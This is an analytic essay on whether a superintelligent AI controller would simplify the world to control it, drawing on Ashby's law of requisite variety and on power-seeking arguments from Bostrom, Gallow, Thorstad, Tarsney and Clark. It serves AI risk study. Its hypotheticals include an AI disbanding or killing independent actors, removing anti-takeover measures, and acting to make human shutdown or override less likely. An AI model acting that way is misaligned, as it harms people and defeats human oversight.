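# Whether a superintelligent controller would reduce the world's variety to control it

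## The argument and the law of requisite variety

In the study of control, a controller is an agent that acts to keep outcomes within a range it prefers, such as a thermostat or a ship's pilot. Researchers on AI risk consider a more powerful controller, a single superintelligent AI that is far more capable than people at nearly every task and has no rival of comparable power. One argument is that such an AI would have reason to make the world simpler, since a simpler world is easier to control. Sotala's *Simplifying the environment* (2016) suggested that agents with almost any goal might find a version of this strategy useful.

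Suppose an AI has the job of keeping a city supplied with food, water and power, whatever its residents do. They change their diets, go on strike, hoard candles before a storm, open restaurants and buy appliances that draw power at odd hours. The AI can cope by building up its own abilities, with more warehouses, more lorries and better forecasts. Or it can restrict what residents do, by issuing everyone the same ration, fixing the hours at which each district cooks and closing down the traders whose decisions it cannot foresee. Either course might keep the city supplied. The question is when a controller would have reason to restrict the residents, what they would lose, and whether the city would become more likely to fail.

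In this story, the AI's final goal, which is what it wants for its own sake, is a supplied city. If closing restaurants helps with that, the AI has a reason to close them even if it doesn't dislike them. This reason is called an instrumental incentive because it comes entirely from how closing them serves the final goal.

Variety is the number of distinguishable states a system can be in. The measure comes from W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a founding text in the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Ashby often expressed variety as a base-2 logarithm, in bits, so a pack of 52 cards has a variety of 5.7 bits. On this scale, the varieties of independent sources can be added together. In one of his exercises, a farmer can tell eight breeds of chick apart (3 bits) but can't tell their sex, while his wife can tell their sex (1 bit) but not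 their breed. Together they can sort chicks into 16 classes, or 4 bits.

### Ashby's law

Ashby derived his law from a game between two players, D (for disturbance) and R (for regulator). D picks a row of a table, then R sees the choice and picks a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome. Ashby required that no outcome appear twice in the same column, so if R never changes its move, every change in D's move changes the outcome.

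The proof is short. A given outcome can appear at most once in each column, so with *c* columns R can use that outcome to answer at most *c* different rows. If there are *r* rows, R must let through at least *r/c* different outcomes. Written with logarithms, where V stands for the variety of the outcomes (O), the disturbances (D) and the responses (R), this becomes

$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R$$

Suppose the city can produce 1,024 distinct disturbances (10 bits) and the AI has 64 distinct responses (6 bits). Over a run of days in which every disturbance occurs, there will be at least 1,024/64 = 16 different outcomes (4 bits). If only four outcomes leave everyone fed, the AI will fail on some of those days, however well it chooses its responses. To keep the city to four outcomes, it would need at least 256 responses (8 bits). This minimum is its requisite variety, the variety of responses a controller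 needs to keep outcomes within a chosen range.

Because the proof concerns arrangements in a table, Ashby remarked that the law "owes nothing to experiment". No invention can overturn it, and it applies to a superintelligence as much as to any other controller. However, the law sets only a lower limit on the variety of outcomes, and a controller may do worse than that limit. If a row of the table contains no good outcome, R will fail on that row no matter how many columns the table has.

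Counting states gives a once-a-century flood the same weight as an ordinary day. Entropy corrects for this by measuring, also in bits, how uncertain or spread out a set of possible states is. It is the sum of each state's probability times the logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. If the city's 1,024 disturbances are equally likely, their entropy is 10 bits, the same as their variety. If one ordinary pattern fills half of all days and the other 1,023 share the rest equally, the entropy is only about 6 bits, although every disturbance is still possible. A controller could therefore make the city more predictable by encouraging habits, without forbidding anything.

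Ashby proved an entropy form of the law as well:

$$H(O) \ge H(D) + H(R|D) - H(R)$$

The middle term on the right is the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known. *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) points out that this term is zero if the controller always gives the same response to the same disturbance. If its responses are erratic, the term is positive and control is worse. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies the law to AI agents, replaces Ashby's variety of responses with the capacity of the controller's information channel, so the controller is also limited by what it can find out.

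### Two ways to close the gap

The AI with 64 responses needs to reduce the number of outcomes from 16 to four. It can either raise its responses to 256 or cut the disturbances from 1,024 to 256. Each is a change of two bits. Halving the number of things the residents might do lowers the minimum number of outcomes as much as doubling the AI's responses does.

One of Ashby's small tables directly shows the effect of removing disturbances. It relaxes his condition, so outcomes repeat within columns. His version gives R a fourth move, which is unnecessary for this example.

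| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | d | a |
| 2 | a | d | a |
| 3 | d | a | a |
| 4 | d | b | a |
| 5 | d | a | b |

If R wants outcome *a*, it can play γ against moves 1 to 4 but has to switch to β against 5, so it must keep watching D. Ashby asked his readers, as an exercise, how R can simplify its play if D never plays 5. R can then play γ every time without watching. If R wants *b* instead, it cannot always win, because rows 2 and 3 contain no *b*. If those two rows are removed, it can. Reducing the number of disturbances can therefore save a controller effort, and it can also let the controller reliably reach a target that no amount of skill could have guaranteed before.

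In Ashby's game, the regulator R can take advantage when the disturbance D happens not to play row 5, but it cannot remove rows from the table. When he stated the law, he took the variety of D as "given and fixed", so the only way to reduce the variety of outcomes was to increase R's variety. The argument about a superintelligent controller begins by dropping that assumption. One of Ashby's own examples shows why this matters for rulers. He wrote that, by the law, Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to only one man-power, though he added that the future would have to test whether this was true. If it is, a dictator's own responses cannot explain most of the quiet in his country. Subordinates may have responded on his behalf, or his subjects may have had fewer things they could do.

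There is also a remedy that leaves both sides of the game alone. A tortoise's shell turns a great many different blows into almost nothing, and the tortoise does not have to tell one blow from another. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an encyclopedia entry by Heylighen and Joslyn, writes such passive buffering into the law as a constant, K:

$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R - K$$

For the city, a reservoir or a full granary provides K. If storage absorbs two bits of disturbance, the floor falls from 4 bits to 2, and the AI may reach its four outcomes without learning anything new or interfering with the residents. Heylighen and Joslyn use K to reject a popular version of the law, in which a controller must always have at least as much variety as whatever disturbs it. A bacterium, for example, copes with a complicated environment even though it has only about two options, to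 increase its random movement or to decrease it.

People draw different advice from the law. Heylighen and Joslyn conclude that a system should build up as much internal variety as it can, because the disturbances it might meet have no limit. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) notes that an environment can have too little variety, in which case controllers should add some. The same paper gives the example of an industrial robot that must install four types of screw and so must be able to tell four situations apart. A factory manager could instead buy only one type of screw. All of these remedies are consistent with Ashby's law, which limits the possible combinations of disturbance, response and outcome but does not determine which remedy a controller will choose. That choice depends on the controller's goals and the resources each remedy requires.

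### Which differences count

A million residents can differ in far more than 1,024 ways, but most of those differences don't require the AI to act differently. A city in which people write sonnets needs the same deliveries as one in which they write limericks, so the law treats the two as one state. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) explicitly counts environmental states as one if they call for the same behaviour from the system. According to *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008), Ashby's law depends heavily on how disturbances are counted, and the method of counting determines whether the law can be applied successfully to the real world.

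This narrows the argument quite a lot, because any incentive the law gives a controller to reduce variety applies only to variety that would call for different responses. The law gives an AI whose goal concerns only calories no reason to interfere with poetry, while an AI whose goal specifies how people spend their evenings has many more differences to deal with.

*An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) objects that Ashby's law does not separate large disturbances from fine ones. A regulator that can respond at a large scale to large-scale fluctuations can work from a coarse description of its surroundings. If a hundred thousand households each change their dinner plans independently, the changes mostly cancel out and the city's total demand for food stays almost the same. A cold snap that makes everyone turn on the heating at once is a single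 event, and it is much harder to absorb.

A controller can also want stable outcomes without wanting a motionless world. Ashby gave the example of a searchlight following an aircraft. The beam swings through a wide range of angles while its angle to the aircraft stays at zero. Similarly, the AI supplying a city wants to hold the gap between demand and delivery constant, so if demand moves, deliveries have to move with it. It can therefore leave the residents free to vary, provided it can keep up with them.

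### The premises

The argument for variety reduction (changing the world so that it has fewer possible states, rather than learning to handle more of them) has five premises, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

1. The controller wants stable outcomes. Theories of rational choice bear on this, as does analysis of particular goals, since some goals reward stability and others do not. Experiments can show whether trained agents in fact avoid surprise or change.
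2. Variety in the world makes those outcomes harder to secure. Ashby's law is the main support. Ecology provides a check, because ecologists have asked for decades whether diverse communities are more stable than uniform ones.
3. The controller is able to reduce variety. The relevant evidence is experiments in which learning systems alter their own future inputs, and observation of whether AI already in use narrows what people write and choose.
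4. Reducing variety costs the controller less than coping with it would. Theory helps here, by asking what better prediction is worth and what a controller loses when it stops learning from a diverse world. The history of managed ecosystems shows what suppressing variation has cost people who tried it.
5. Nothing in the controller's goal counts against reducing variety. This turns on what the goal contains. Moral argument can show what people would lose, and so what a goal ought to contain, but it cannot show what the goal of an actual AI will be.

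If the first three premises hold, the controller has some reason to reduce variety. That is a weak conclusion, since agents have some reason to do many things they never do. To show that the controller has reason on balance to reduce variety, the argument also needs the premises about the resources this would take and about the rest of the goal.

The premise about cost looks like the shakiest of the five, partly because restricting people is itself a control problem. If the AI imposes a ration, some residents will start a black market, which the AI must then regulate. Each new way of evading the ration adds a row to the table. But a single restriction can also block many different actions, as the tortoise's shell does, and an AI with no rival may face little effective resistance. Ashby's arithmetic counts a bit of disturbance and a bit of response equally, but there is no reason to expect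 that removing one is as hard as adding the other in practice.

### Standardizing, removing actors and removing surprises

"Reducing variety" can refer to at least three things a controller might do. Suppose the city's 1,024 disturbances are the product of 16 patterns of food demand, 8 courses of action open to an independent association of hauliers, and 8 combinations of weather and crop disease. That makes 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 bits. The AI still has 6 bits of response and, for simplicity, no granary.

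Standardizing everyone's ration removes the 4 bits of variety in demand and lowers the minimum variety in outcomes from 4 bits to zero. Standardizing can be harmless or even beneficial. A British traffic light has three lamps that could show eight combinations, but Ashby observed that it uses only four, and few drivers would want the others. In another of his examples, a prisoner's wife asks to send her husband a cup of coffee, and the warder suspects that the couple have agreed on a code. The warder doesn't know the code, so he fixes everything that could vary, making sure that the drink is always coffee, is always sweet and never comes with a spoon, until the cup can carry no message. In 1970 Conant and Ashby argued that a brain must form a model of its environment to regulate successfully. The warder needs a much simpler model than a codebreaker would, but he still has to think of every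 feature of the cup that might vary.

An independent actor is a person, group or other AI whose choices the controller does not determine. The AI could remove the hauliers by disbanding them, taking over their decisions or, in the extreme case, killing them. This would remove 3 bits of disturbance and lower the floor to 1 bit if the AI kept all 64 of its responses. But hauliers also deliver goods. If half of the responses relied on them, the AI would have only 32 left (5 bits), and the floor would be 7 − 5 = 2 bits. Actors who cause disturbances often supply responses as well, which hailstorms rarely do.

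Removing sources of surprise means stopping unexpected events where they begin. Growing the city's food indoors would remove the 3 bits that come from weather and crop disease, and would leave every resident as free as before. Banning research so that nobody invents a new appliance would also remove a source of surprise, but people would lose much more.

Evidence that a controller would reduce variety in one way need not show that it would do so in others. An agent in a simulation that learns to shut a door on a noisy machine has removed a source of surprise. Its behaviour is poor evidence that a more capable agent would get rid of people, because people can anticipate the threat and respond. They can resist, hide or offer the controller a deal, such as promising to order their groceries a week in advance to make demand more predictable.

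## Why planners simplify their surroundings

In the early 1990s, AI planning researchers considered the choice between learning to cope with a varied world and rearranging it. A planning program picks a sequence of actions that should lead to a goal. *Learning and Enforcement* (Hammond, 1990) observed that machine learning assumes a world stable enough to make learning useful, and that people imposed much of this stability to make learning and planning easier. According to *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity* (Hammond and Converse, 1991), an artificial agent that acts in the same world for a long time can also create and maintain the regularities it relies on instead of discovering them.

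Hammond, Converse and Grass distinguished six kinds of stability in *The stabilization of environments* (1995). The table pairs their everyday examples with things the AI supplying a city might do.

| Kind of stability | Everyday case | In the city |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Socks always go in the same drawer | Keep each food in the same warehouse |
| Schedule | Dinner is at the same time every day | Fix the hours at which each district cooks |
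| Resource availability | Supplies that a plan uses up are always in stock | Refill granaries before they run low |
| Satisfaction of goals together | People check their mail on the way into the building | Deliver food and collect rubbish on one trip |
| Plan use | A traveller always reaches a conference as late as he can and leaves late on the last day | Send lorries on the same rounds whatever people order |
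| Cues | A paper left on a desk reminds its owner to read it | Label crates so that drivers know where they go |

Only the fixed cooking hours restrict the residents. The other five change where the AI keeps things or how it works. The traveller's plan lets him book his flights before he has seen the programme, and it makes his own behaviour more uniform without changing the conference. So the fact that planners stabilize their surroundings is mostly evidence that they organize their own affairs, and much weaker evidence that they would organize other people's.

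Kirsh (1995), in *The Intelligent Use of Space*, explains that a planner faces less uncertainty and needs fewer contingency plans if it keeps returning the world to states it already knows how to handle. Skilled workers, he writes, can stay within their routines either by extending their skills to more cases or by making their surroundings less variable. To make their surroundings less variable, they use what he calls jigs, such as a vice that holds a piece of wood still.

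Kirsh distinguishes physical constraints, such as a wedge that limits what anyone can do with a door, from cues, such as a large supermarket display. The display changes what shoppers tend to buy but leaves every other product on the shelf, so it can lower the entropy of their choices without lowering the variety of options.

In *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself*, Kirsh argues that rearranging the world is useful because any one creature can do only some things well. An animal built to run fast on flat ground is unlikely to be agile on rocks too, so it gains if it can make a path. A superintelligent AI would have fewer such limits, so it would have less need to change its surroundings, but it would also have more power to change them. Kirsh notes that microeconomics assumes a single firm cannot change the price of its product or the supply of its raw materials. That assumption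 would fail for an AI with no rivals.

### Means that many goals share

Hammond and his colleagues considered agents with everyday tasks. Nobody yet knows what goals a superintelligent AI would have, so any claim about its behavior needs a reason that doesn't depend on those goals. Bostrom (2012) offered one in *The Superintelligent Will*, which he called the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi and an AI that wants only paperclips would both have reason to stay in existence, keep their present goals, become more intelligent, improve their technology and acquire resources.

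The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008. He called these tendencies "basic drives" and expected advanced AI systems to have them unless something explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge. Hardly anyone has an urge to file a tax return, for example, even though filing one helps people achieve many different goals.

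Bostrom doesn't include simplifying the world among the means he discusses. He does say that the pi-calculating AI would often have reason to eliminate potential threats, and that people might be among them. This could lead it to remove independent actors, but because they were threats rather than because they were hard to predict. That reason would apply to an enemy it could predict perfectly, but not to a harmless person whose behavior it couldn't predict.

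The thesis is also informal. It lists considerations in favour of each means without proving that they outweigh the drawbacks, and decision theorists have to settle whether rational choice generates such reasons. Bostrom cautions that a superintelligence might pursue a shared means by methods people would never think of. So even if an AI had reason to want a simpler world, we could not infer that it would simplify it by, for example, closing restaurants.

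### The cost of search

Sotala's *Simplifying the environment* proposes adding simplification to the list of means shared by agents with different goals, because a world with more interacting parts is harder to predict. Go is harder than chess because it allows more moves and because the effects of a single stone are hard to foresee. An agent that simplifies its surroundings can therefore plan with less computing power, whatever its goal.

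A planner that looks six moves ahead, with 20 options at each move, has 20⁶ = 64 million lines of play to examine. With 10 options a move, it has 10⁶ = 1 million. Halving the options divides the work by 64 because the saving repeats at every move. In Ashby's game, halving the disturbances helped the controller as much as doubling its responses once, but in this search, halving the options helps as much as doubling the computing power six times. The saving grows as the planner looks further ahead. At 12 moves, a computer that checks a million lines a second would need about 130 years with 20 options a move, and less than 12 days with 10.

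These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of reducing other people's options, because they count the planner's own moves as well as everyone else's. If the AI and the residents take turns, and the AI halves the residents' options while keeping all 20 of its own, it still has 20³ × 10³ = 8 million lines to examine, which is only an eightfold saving. The AI could save exactly as much by ignoring half of its own options and leaving the residents alone.

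Good planners don't examine every possible line of moves. If experience has taught the AI to consider only the three most likely options at each move, looking six moves ahead gives it 3⁶ = 729 lines to examine. Removing ten options that it would have ignored anyway doesn't shorten the search. To reduce its computation, a planner therefore has reason to remove only the options it can't safely ignore, which may be a small share of what people do.

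A planner can also save effort by turning down hard tasks, a strategy that Kirsh calls "Just Say No". A beaver that rejects a difficult stream makes dam-building easier without changing the stream. But turning down hard tasks can also mean missing their rewards, as a weaker male that backs away from every fight may never win several mates. Bostrom mentions a more drastic way to save effort. The larva of the sea squirt swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain, which it now has little need for.

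### Testing the examples

Few of Sotala's examples clearly show an agent simplifying the world to save on search. The one involving an AI was AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that supposedly gave up points to make the rest of the game easier to compute. When a commenter on *Simplifying the environment* asked whether anyone had observed this, Sotala replied that he had seen people give it as the reason for AlphaGo's narrow wins, but knew of no source he could cite in a formal context. A simpler explanation is that a program trying to maximize its chance of winning gains nothing from a bigger margin, so it will give up points for a slightly safer win even if the game becomes no easier to compute.

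The same commenter thought that risk aversion could explain why people buy insurance and prefer the status quo. An extra pound matters less to people the more money they have, so paying an insurer more than the average loss can be sensible. And if life is tolerable, a change may be more likely to do harm than good. Neither explanation depends on how hard the world is to predict, and Sotala accepted both as good points. Insurance also leaves the world as varied as before, since it steadies a homeowner's finances without changing what can happen to the house.

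The commenter also suggested that the drive to simplify is part of a broader drive for efficiency. Sotala had said something similar when he described it as a possible part of cognitive enhancement or resource acquisition. I doubt the reclassification matters much to residents whose restaurants the AI has closed. But it does mean that the AI would weigh simplification against every other way of saving effort, such as building more computers or writing a better search program.

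A small benefit might still be enough if nothing weighed against it. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it might keep counting them forever, because each count makes success very slightly more certain and the AI has no other use for its resources. An AI like this might simplify the world for a tiny gain in predictability, provided it lost nothing it cared about.

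### Simplifying by adding structure

Several of Sotala's other examples work by adding things to the world. Programmers write layers of software that hide the details underneath, and builders put up houses that keep indoor conditions steady. A street of houses has more variety, in the sense of distinguishable states, than the field it replaced, since every door can be open or shut and every boiler on or off. But the residents have fewer situations to deal with, because the houses keep out the weather.

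Agre and Horswill describe in *Lifeworld Analysis* how hospitals control infection in a similar way. Staff keep operating rooms cleaner than hallways, sterilize critical instruments after use and assume that any tongue depressor in the bin is dirty. The alternative would be to monitor every patient constantly and treat each infection once it became severe. These conventions spare staff from having to work out which surfaces carry germs, which nobody can see. They also lead to a lot of unnecessary washing, since staff would go on disinfecting the bathrooms even if the hospital briefly had no patients.

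Extra options can also help. Kirsh lists tools as one way to improve a task by adding choices, and he cites simulations by Batali and Kitcher of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. When players could sit out a round, the average result improved. The city's AI might find that hauliers cause less disruption if they can turn down jobs in advance than if it forbids them to strike.

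If people usually simplify by adding structure, their example only weakly supports the claim that a controller would reduce variety. It suggests that a controller would try to make the world more predictable, which might leave residents with fewer options or more.

### When a planner has reason to keep the world complicated

Sotala acknowledged that agents with rivals can gain from complexity. Go players who are losing sometimes complicate the game, hoping to make it harder for their opponent to read and to get lucky. An agent that copes with complexity better than its competitors has reason to preserve it, or even add to it. An AI that still had human opponents might complicate whichever parts of its plan they could otherwise predict and thwart, much as people encrypt messages and squid release ink.

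A controller with no rival would lack this reason, so the argument for simplification is strongest for a single dominant AI. But such an AI might not know it was alone. Bostrom warns that when a superintelligence is unsure whether others like it exist, strategic considerations complicate its instrumental reasons in ways nobody fully understands.

Complexity might also protect people. In *Simplifying the environment*, Sotala suggested "active honeypots", measures that would make the human response to a takeover much harder to model. The AI might need to eliminate them before it could act, and doing so would expose it. The honeypots would fail against an AI that could plan around them, or whose plan would work however people responded.

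Destroying things can also make the world harder to predict. Sotala pointed out that an AI could use existing human research to understand the world as it is, but that destroying the present order would create one that nobody had studied. The city's association of hauliers, for example, has eight possible courses of action, or 3 bits of variety. Suppose years of records show that it only ever takes two of them, equally often, so the AI faces 1 bit of uncertainty. If the AI disbands the association and the remaining drivers can do only four things, variety falls to 2 bits. But the old records don't show how these drivers will behave on their own, so the AI has to treat all four actions as equally likely, and its uncertainty doubles to 2 bits. It might learn their habits in time, but until then it is worse at predicting the city, even though the city is simpler.

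## Whether rational choice favours predictable outcomes

An AI might want a simpler city because of a particular goal. A more general argument would show that rational agents lean towards predictable results whatever their goals. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to look for such tendencies and found that an AI whose desires are unknown is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.

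Gallow asks which acts the AI would choose after considering their drawbacks and risks, rather than what would be useful for it to have. Being a billionaire would help Gallow get what he wants, for example, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time and would probably fail.

### Drawing desires at random

Suppose nobody knows what the AI running the city wants. Gallow represents the AI's desires as a list of numbers, one for each possible history of the world, with higher numbers for histories the AI prefers. The AI evaluates an act by averaging the numbers for the histories that might follow, weighted by their probabilities. This average is the act's expected utility, and the AI picks the act with the highest expected utility.

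Gallow draws the numbers at random, under three conditions. Every history's number has the same expected value, and is as likely to be above that value by a given amount as below it by the same amount. The numbers are independent, so knowing how much the AI likes one history doesn't help predict how much it likes another.

Under these conditions, the AI is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, even if one is much riskier. For example, suppose a fixed ration leads to one certain history, while open trade leads to one of three, each equally likely. For any set of desires that favours the ration, we can flip the value of each history around the expected value, so that a history 3 points above it moves to 3 points below. The flipped desires favour open trade and are exactly as probable as the originals, so for every possible AI that prefers the ration, there is an equally likely one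 that prefers open trade.

### Three or more acts

Suppose the AI also has a third act, such as licensing a few restaurants, which has two equally likely results. The expected utility of open trade is an average of three random numbers, which usually lies near the middle because high and low numbers tend to cancel out. The ration's expected utility is a single random number, so it is more likely to be very high or very low. This wider spread favours the ration, because the AI chooses whichever of the three acts has the highest expected utility. A very high number leads it to choose the ration, and a very low number hurts the ration's chances no more than a slightly low one.

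Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each history that might follow, adding the squares and taking the square root:

$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

He calls this the magnitude. For an act equally likely to lead to either of two histories, the magnitude is √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71. If the AI's desires follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the act's magnitude, and an act with a larger magnitude is more likely to have the highest expected utility. The proof also requires that no two acts can lead to the same history, which is true if each history includes the act.

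| Act | Possible histories | Magnitude | Chance of being the best act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ration | 1, certain | 1 | 37.5% |
| Licensed restaurants | 2, equally likely | 0.71 | 32.4% |
| Open trade | 3, equally likely | 0.58 | 30.1% |

The last column follows from Gallow's assumptions. His illustration, which also has three acts, gives chances of about 38%, 33% and 29%. With no bias, each would be 33%, so the effect is small. The ration is also the act most likely to come last, again with probability 37.5%, so a random AI is as likely to rank it worst as best.

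The bias can be larger when there are more acts. If the AI has one certain act and nine others that each split evenly among four histories, it chooses the certain one about 24% of the time, instead of the 10% expected without the bias. But it can't choose any single act more than half the time, because the chosen act has to beat every rival, and an act beats any particular rival only half the time.

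A bias towards leaving less to chance may also favour doing less. Gallow notes that an AI cannot know in advance what it would choose after improving its own intelligence, so the bias counts, if anything, against self-improvement. If the AI is a novel and disruptive agent, it might even leave less to chance by ending its own existence than by continuing it.

### Would the AI remove other agents?

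Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* for comment. A reader asked whether the bias would favour eliminating other agents, since the world would be more predictable without them. This is close to Sotala's proposal about simplifying the world.

Gallow replied that by "bias" he meant only that the AI would choose an act with a probability above 1 in N, where N is the number of acts available. He said readers should still think it very unlikely that the AI would try to eliminate anyone. In the published paper, he compares this to asking someone for a number between one and a billion. People like round numbers, so they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still unlikely to say either.

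That is right about any particular number, but a person may well pick one of the round numbers. Similarly, many plans that are each unlikely could all involve removing people, and their combined probability could be high. Gallow's reply shows that the bias doesn't make removal likely, but removal could still be likely for other reasons.

Another reader made the related objection that nearly all of the best plans may begin with the same step, such as improving technology, even if any two complete plans are equally likely to be preferred. Gallow granted that a step which opens up more choices will appear in more plans, but said that such plans also leave more to chance and that he had no idea which effect would be larger.

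Gallow also warned that the attempt to remove people might be unpredictable, even if a world without them would be predictable. People would respond, and may be harder to predict when something is trying to kill them. I think this is his best reply, but its strength depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed.

Suppose that the city's hauliers, if left alone, will take one of eight equally likely courses of action. That gives a magnitude of 0.35. Disbanding them has a 50% chance of working, which would leave only one possible result. If it fails, it starts a conflict with 64 equally likely results. Disbanding them raises the entropy from 3 bits to 4, so the future is less certain in that sense, but it also raises the magnitude to 0.50. By Gallow's measure, the AI therefore leaves less to chance if it disbands them. If the plan has only a 25% chance of working, its magnitude is 0.27, and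 the AI leaves less to chance by doing nothing. Gallow's reply is therefore weakest for an AI with no rival, whose plans would rarely fail.

The example also shows that a bias towards high magnitude is different from a bias towards low variety. Disbanding the hauliers increases the number of possible results from 8 to 65, but the magnitude still rises because one of those results is very likely.

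Gallow's other reply relied on a separate bias towards acts that allow more choices later. In one of his examples, an AI is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are five prizes and the AI is equally likely to want any of them most, it will wait on the first day 80% of the time. Gallow suggested that a future without people might give the AI fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on it. The bias towards more choices would then count against removing people, though he did not know how the two biases would interact.

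The number of decisions people force on the AI seems a poor guide here, since people could also end all its choices by switching it off. A better reason for the AI to leave the hauliers alone is that it could disband them next year, but might be unable to bring them back afterwards. But this is only a reason to wait, and the AI might still act years later.

### Are random desires a fair guess?

Several readers of the draft doubted that an AI's desires about different histories would be independent, because an agent should value similar histories similarly. For example, an AI that wants only to keep a city supplied doesn't care which of two futures it gets if the city is equally well supplied in both. If its desires for the histories that might follow from any one act have a correlation of 0.9, high and low values hardly cancel out. The bias then almost disappears, and the chances in the table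 become 33.6%, 33.3% and 33.1%.

The symmetry condition also matters. Suppose the AI values only one history in ten, all equally, and considers the rest worthless. Offered a certain history or an even gamble between two others, it will prefer the gamble about 17% of the time and the certain history about 10% of the time, and will otherwise be indifferent. The gamble has two chances of including a history it values, so here the bias favours the act that leaves more to chance.

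A more basic problem is that developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. Gallow acknowledged that training an AI for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task, but he set this aside to examine Bostrom's argument. One reader of the draft replied that the only non-arbitrary way to assign probabilities to goals is to base them on the goals that training produces.

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), makes this objection to a wider group of results. These power-seeking theorems are meant to prove that agents with many different goals will seek power. Thorstad criticizes their "designer neutrality", meaning that they assume little or nothing about the people who design an AI. We want to know what will happen given the choices designers make, but these theorems mostly describe what would happen if designers used no judgment.

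In a later version of the paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad imagines that he can either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would turn him into a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of swaps that would make him a criminal, yet it hardly makes him more dangerous.

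Thorstad also asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to imagine being superintelligent with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, its answer was no, because that would cause unnecessary harm. This is some evidence that training can teach a model to recognise limits that its instructions leave out. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about how a far more capable agent would act.

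Training could also make an AI favour predictability more than a random agent would. If a company rewards its AI for steady deliveries, the AI may come to care about steadiness. The objection to random desires therefore weakens Gallow's reassurance as well as Bostrom's warning, since both depend on what to expect when we know nothing about the AI's goals.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) questions whether an AI would have a single set of priorities. It points out that arguments about shared means tend to treat an agent as an optimizer with one overriding goal, whereas humans and other evolved agents have no single utility function. Gallow's agents can want many things, but all their desires must fit on one scale. His results wouldn't apply to an AI with conflicting motives and no fixed way of trading them off.

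### Keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved one of the power-seeking theorems that Thorstad examines. In their model, an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. They showed that, under certain conditions, at least as many ways of reassigning the rewards among the states favour the act that leads to more options as favour the act that leads to fewer. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so most assignments favour avoiding it.

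Thorstad replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent also can't leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there. Counting one sheep seems much like counting another, so the extra states shouldn't make Dreamland more attractive. But then the number of states an act leads to is a poor guide to whether an agent will choose it. Gallow's independence condition has a similar weakness, since it assumes the AI might feel completely differently about two histories that differ only in who ate soup.

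Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and Thorstad with a version of the argument that doesn't assume independence. He assumes an AI is no more likely to favour one outcome than another, no set of desires is ruled out in advance, and the AI isn't indifferent to everything. He then compares the lotteries (sets of probabilities over outcomes) that the AI could bring about after each act. If one act makes available every lottery that another does and some more, the AI is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first act extends the AI's abilities in every direction, the AI is almost certain to choose it.

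Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely look like this, because most acts close off some possibilities and open others. Disbanding the hauliers might let the AI guarantee a delivery schedule, but it would also rule out futures in which the association survives. Neither set of lotteries contains the other, so this result doesn't determine which act the AI would choose. Tarsney thinks such results are more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. They would therefore matter most if people's independent choices were the last obstacle to the AI gaining that much power.

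He also shows that information never reduces an agent's options if getting it uses no resources, since the agent can ignore what it learns. So studying the hauliers has an advantage over disbanding them, provided the study uses none of the AI's resources.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, avoids assigning probabilities to goals. If people can switch an AI off or change its goal, it can expect to achieve less of its current goal. An AI that regards its goal as settled and sees no value in human correction therefore has some reason to make an override less likely, unless the goal depends on the welfare of the people who can override it. This reason disappears, and can even reverse, if the AI is unsure what its goal should be and expects people to correct its mistakes. Clark also accepts that showing the direction of an incentive without its strength is not enough to predict what an AI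 will do.

Even if Clark is right, the AI has reason to reduce only its uncertainty about whether people will override it. That might lead it to disband a group that was planning to switch it off. But it could also comply with people's wishes, influence their decisions or make itself indispensable, all without closing any of the city's restaurants.

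## Which goals create the incentive

Gallow and Tarsney asked what an AI would do if nobody knew its goal. If we know the goal, we can check whether changing people's behaviour would help the AI achieve it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to run this check on a diagram.

The diagram has a point for the AI's decision, a point for its objective and a point for each relevant thing in the world. An arrow runs from each point to whatever it directly affects. The AI can have an instrumental incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that thing, to the objective. For the city, the path would be:

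decision → residents' behaviour → objective

The first arrow is missing if the AI can't influence the residents, and the second is missing if nothing the residents do affects the objective. In either case, the AI has no reason to change their behaviour as a means to its goal.

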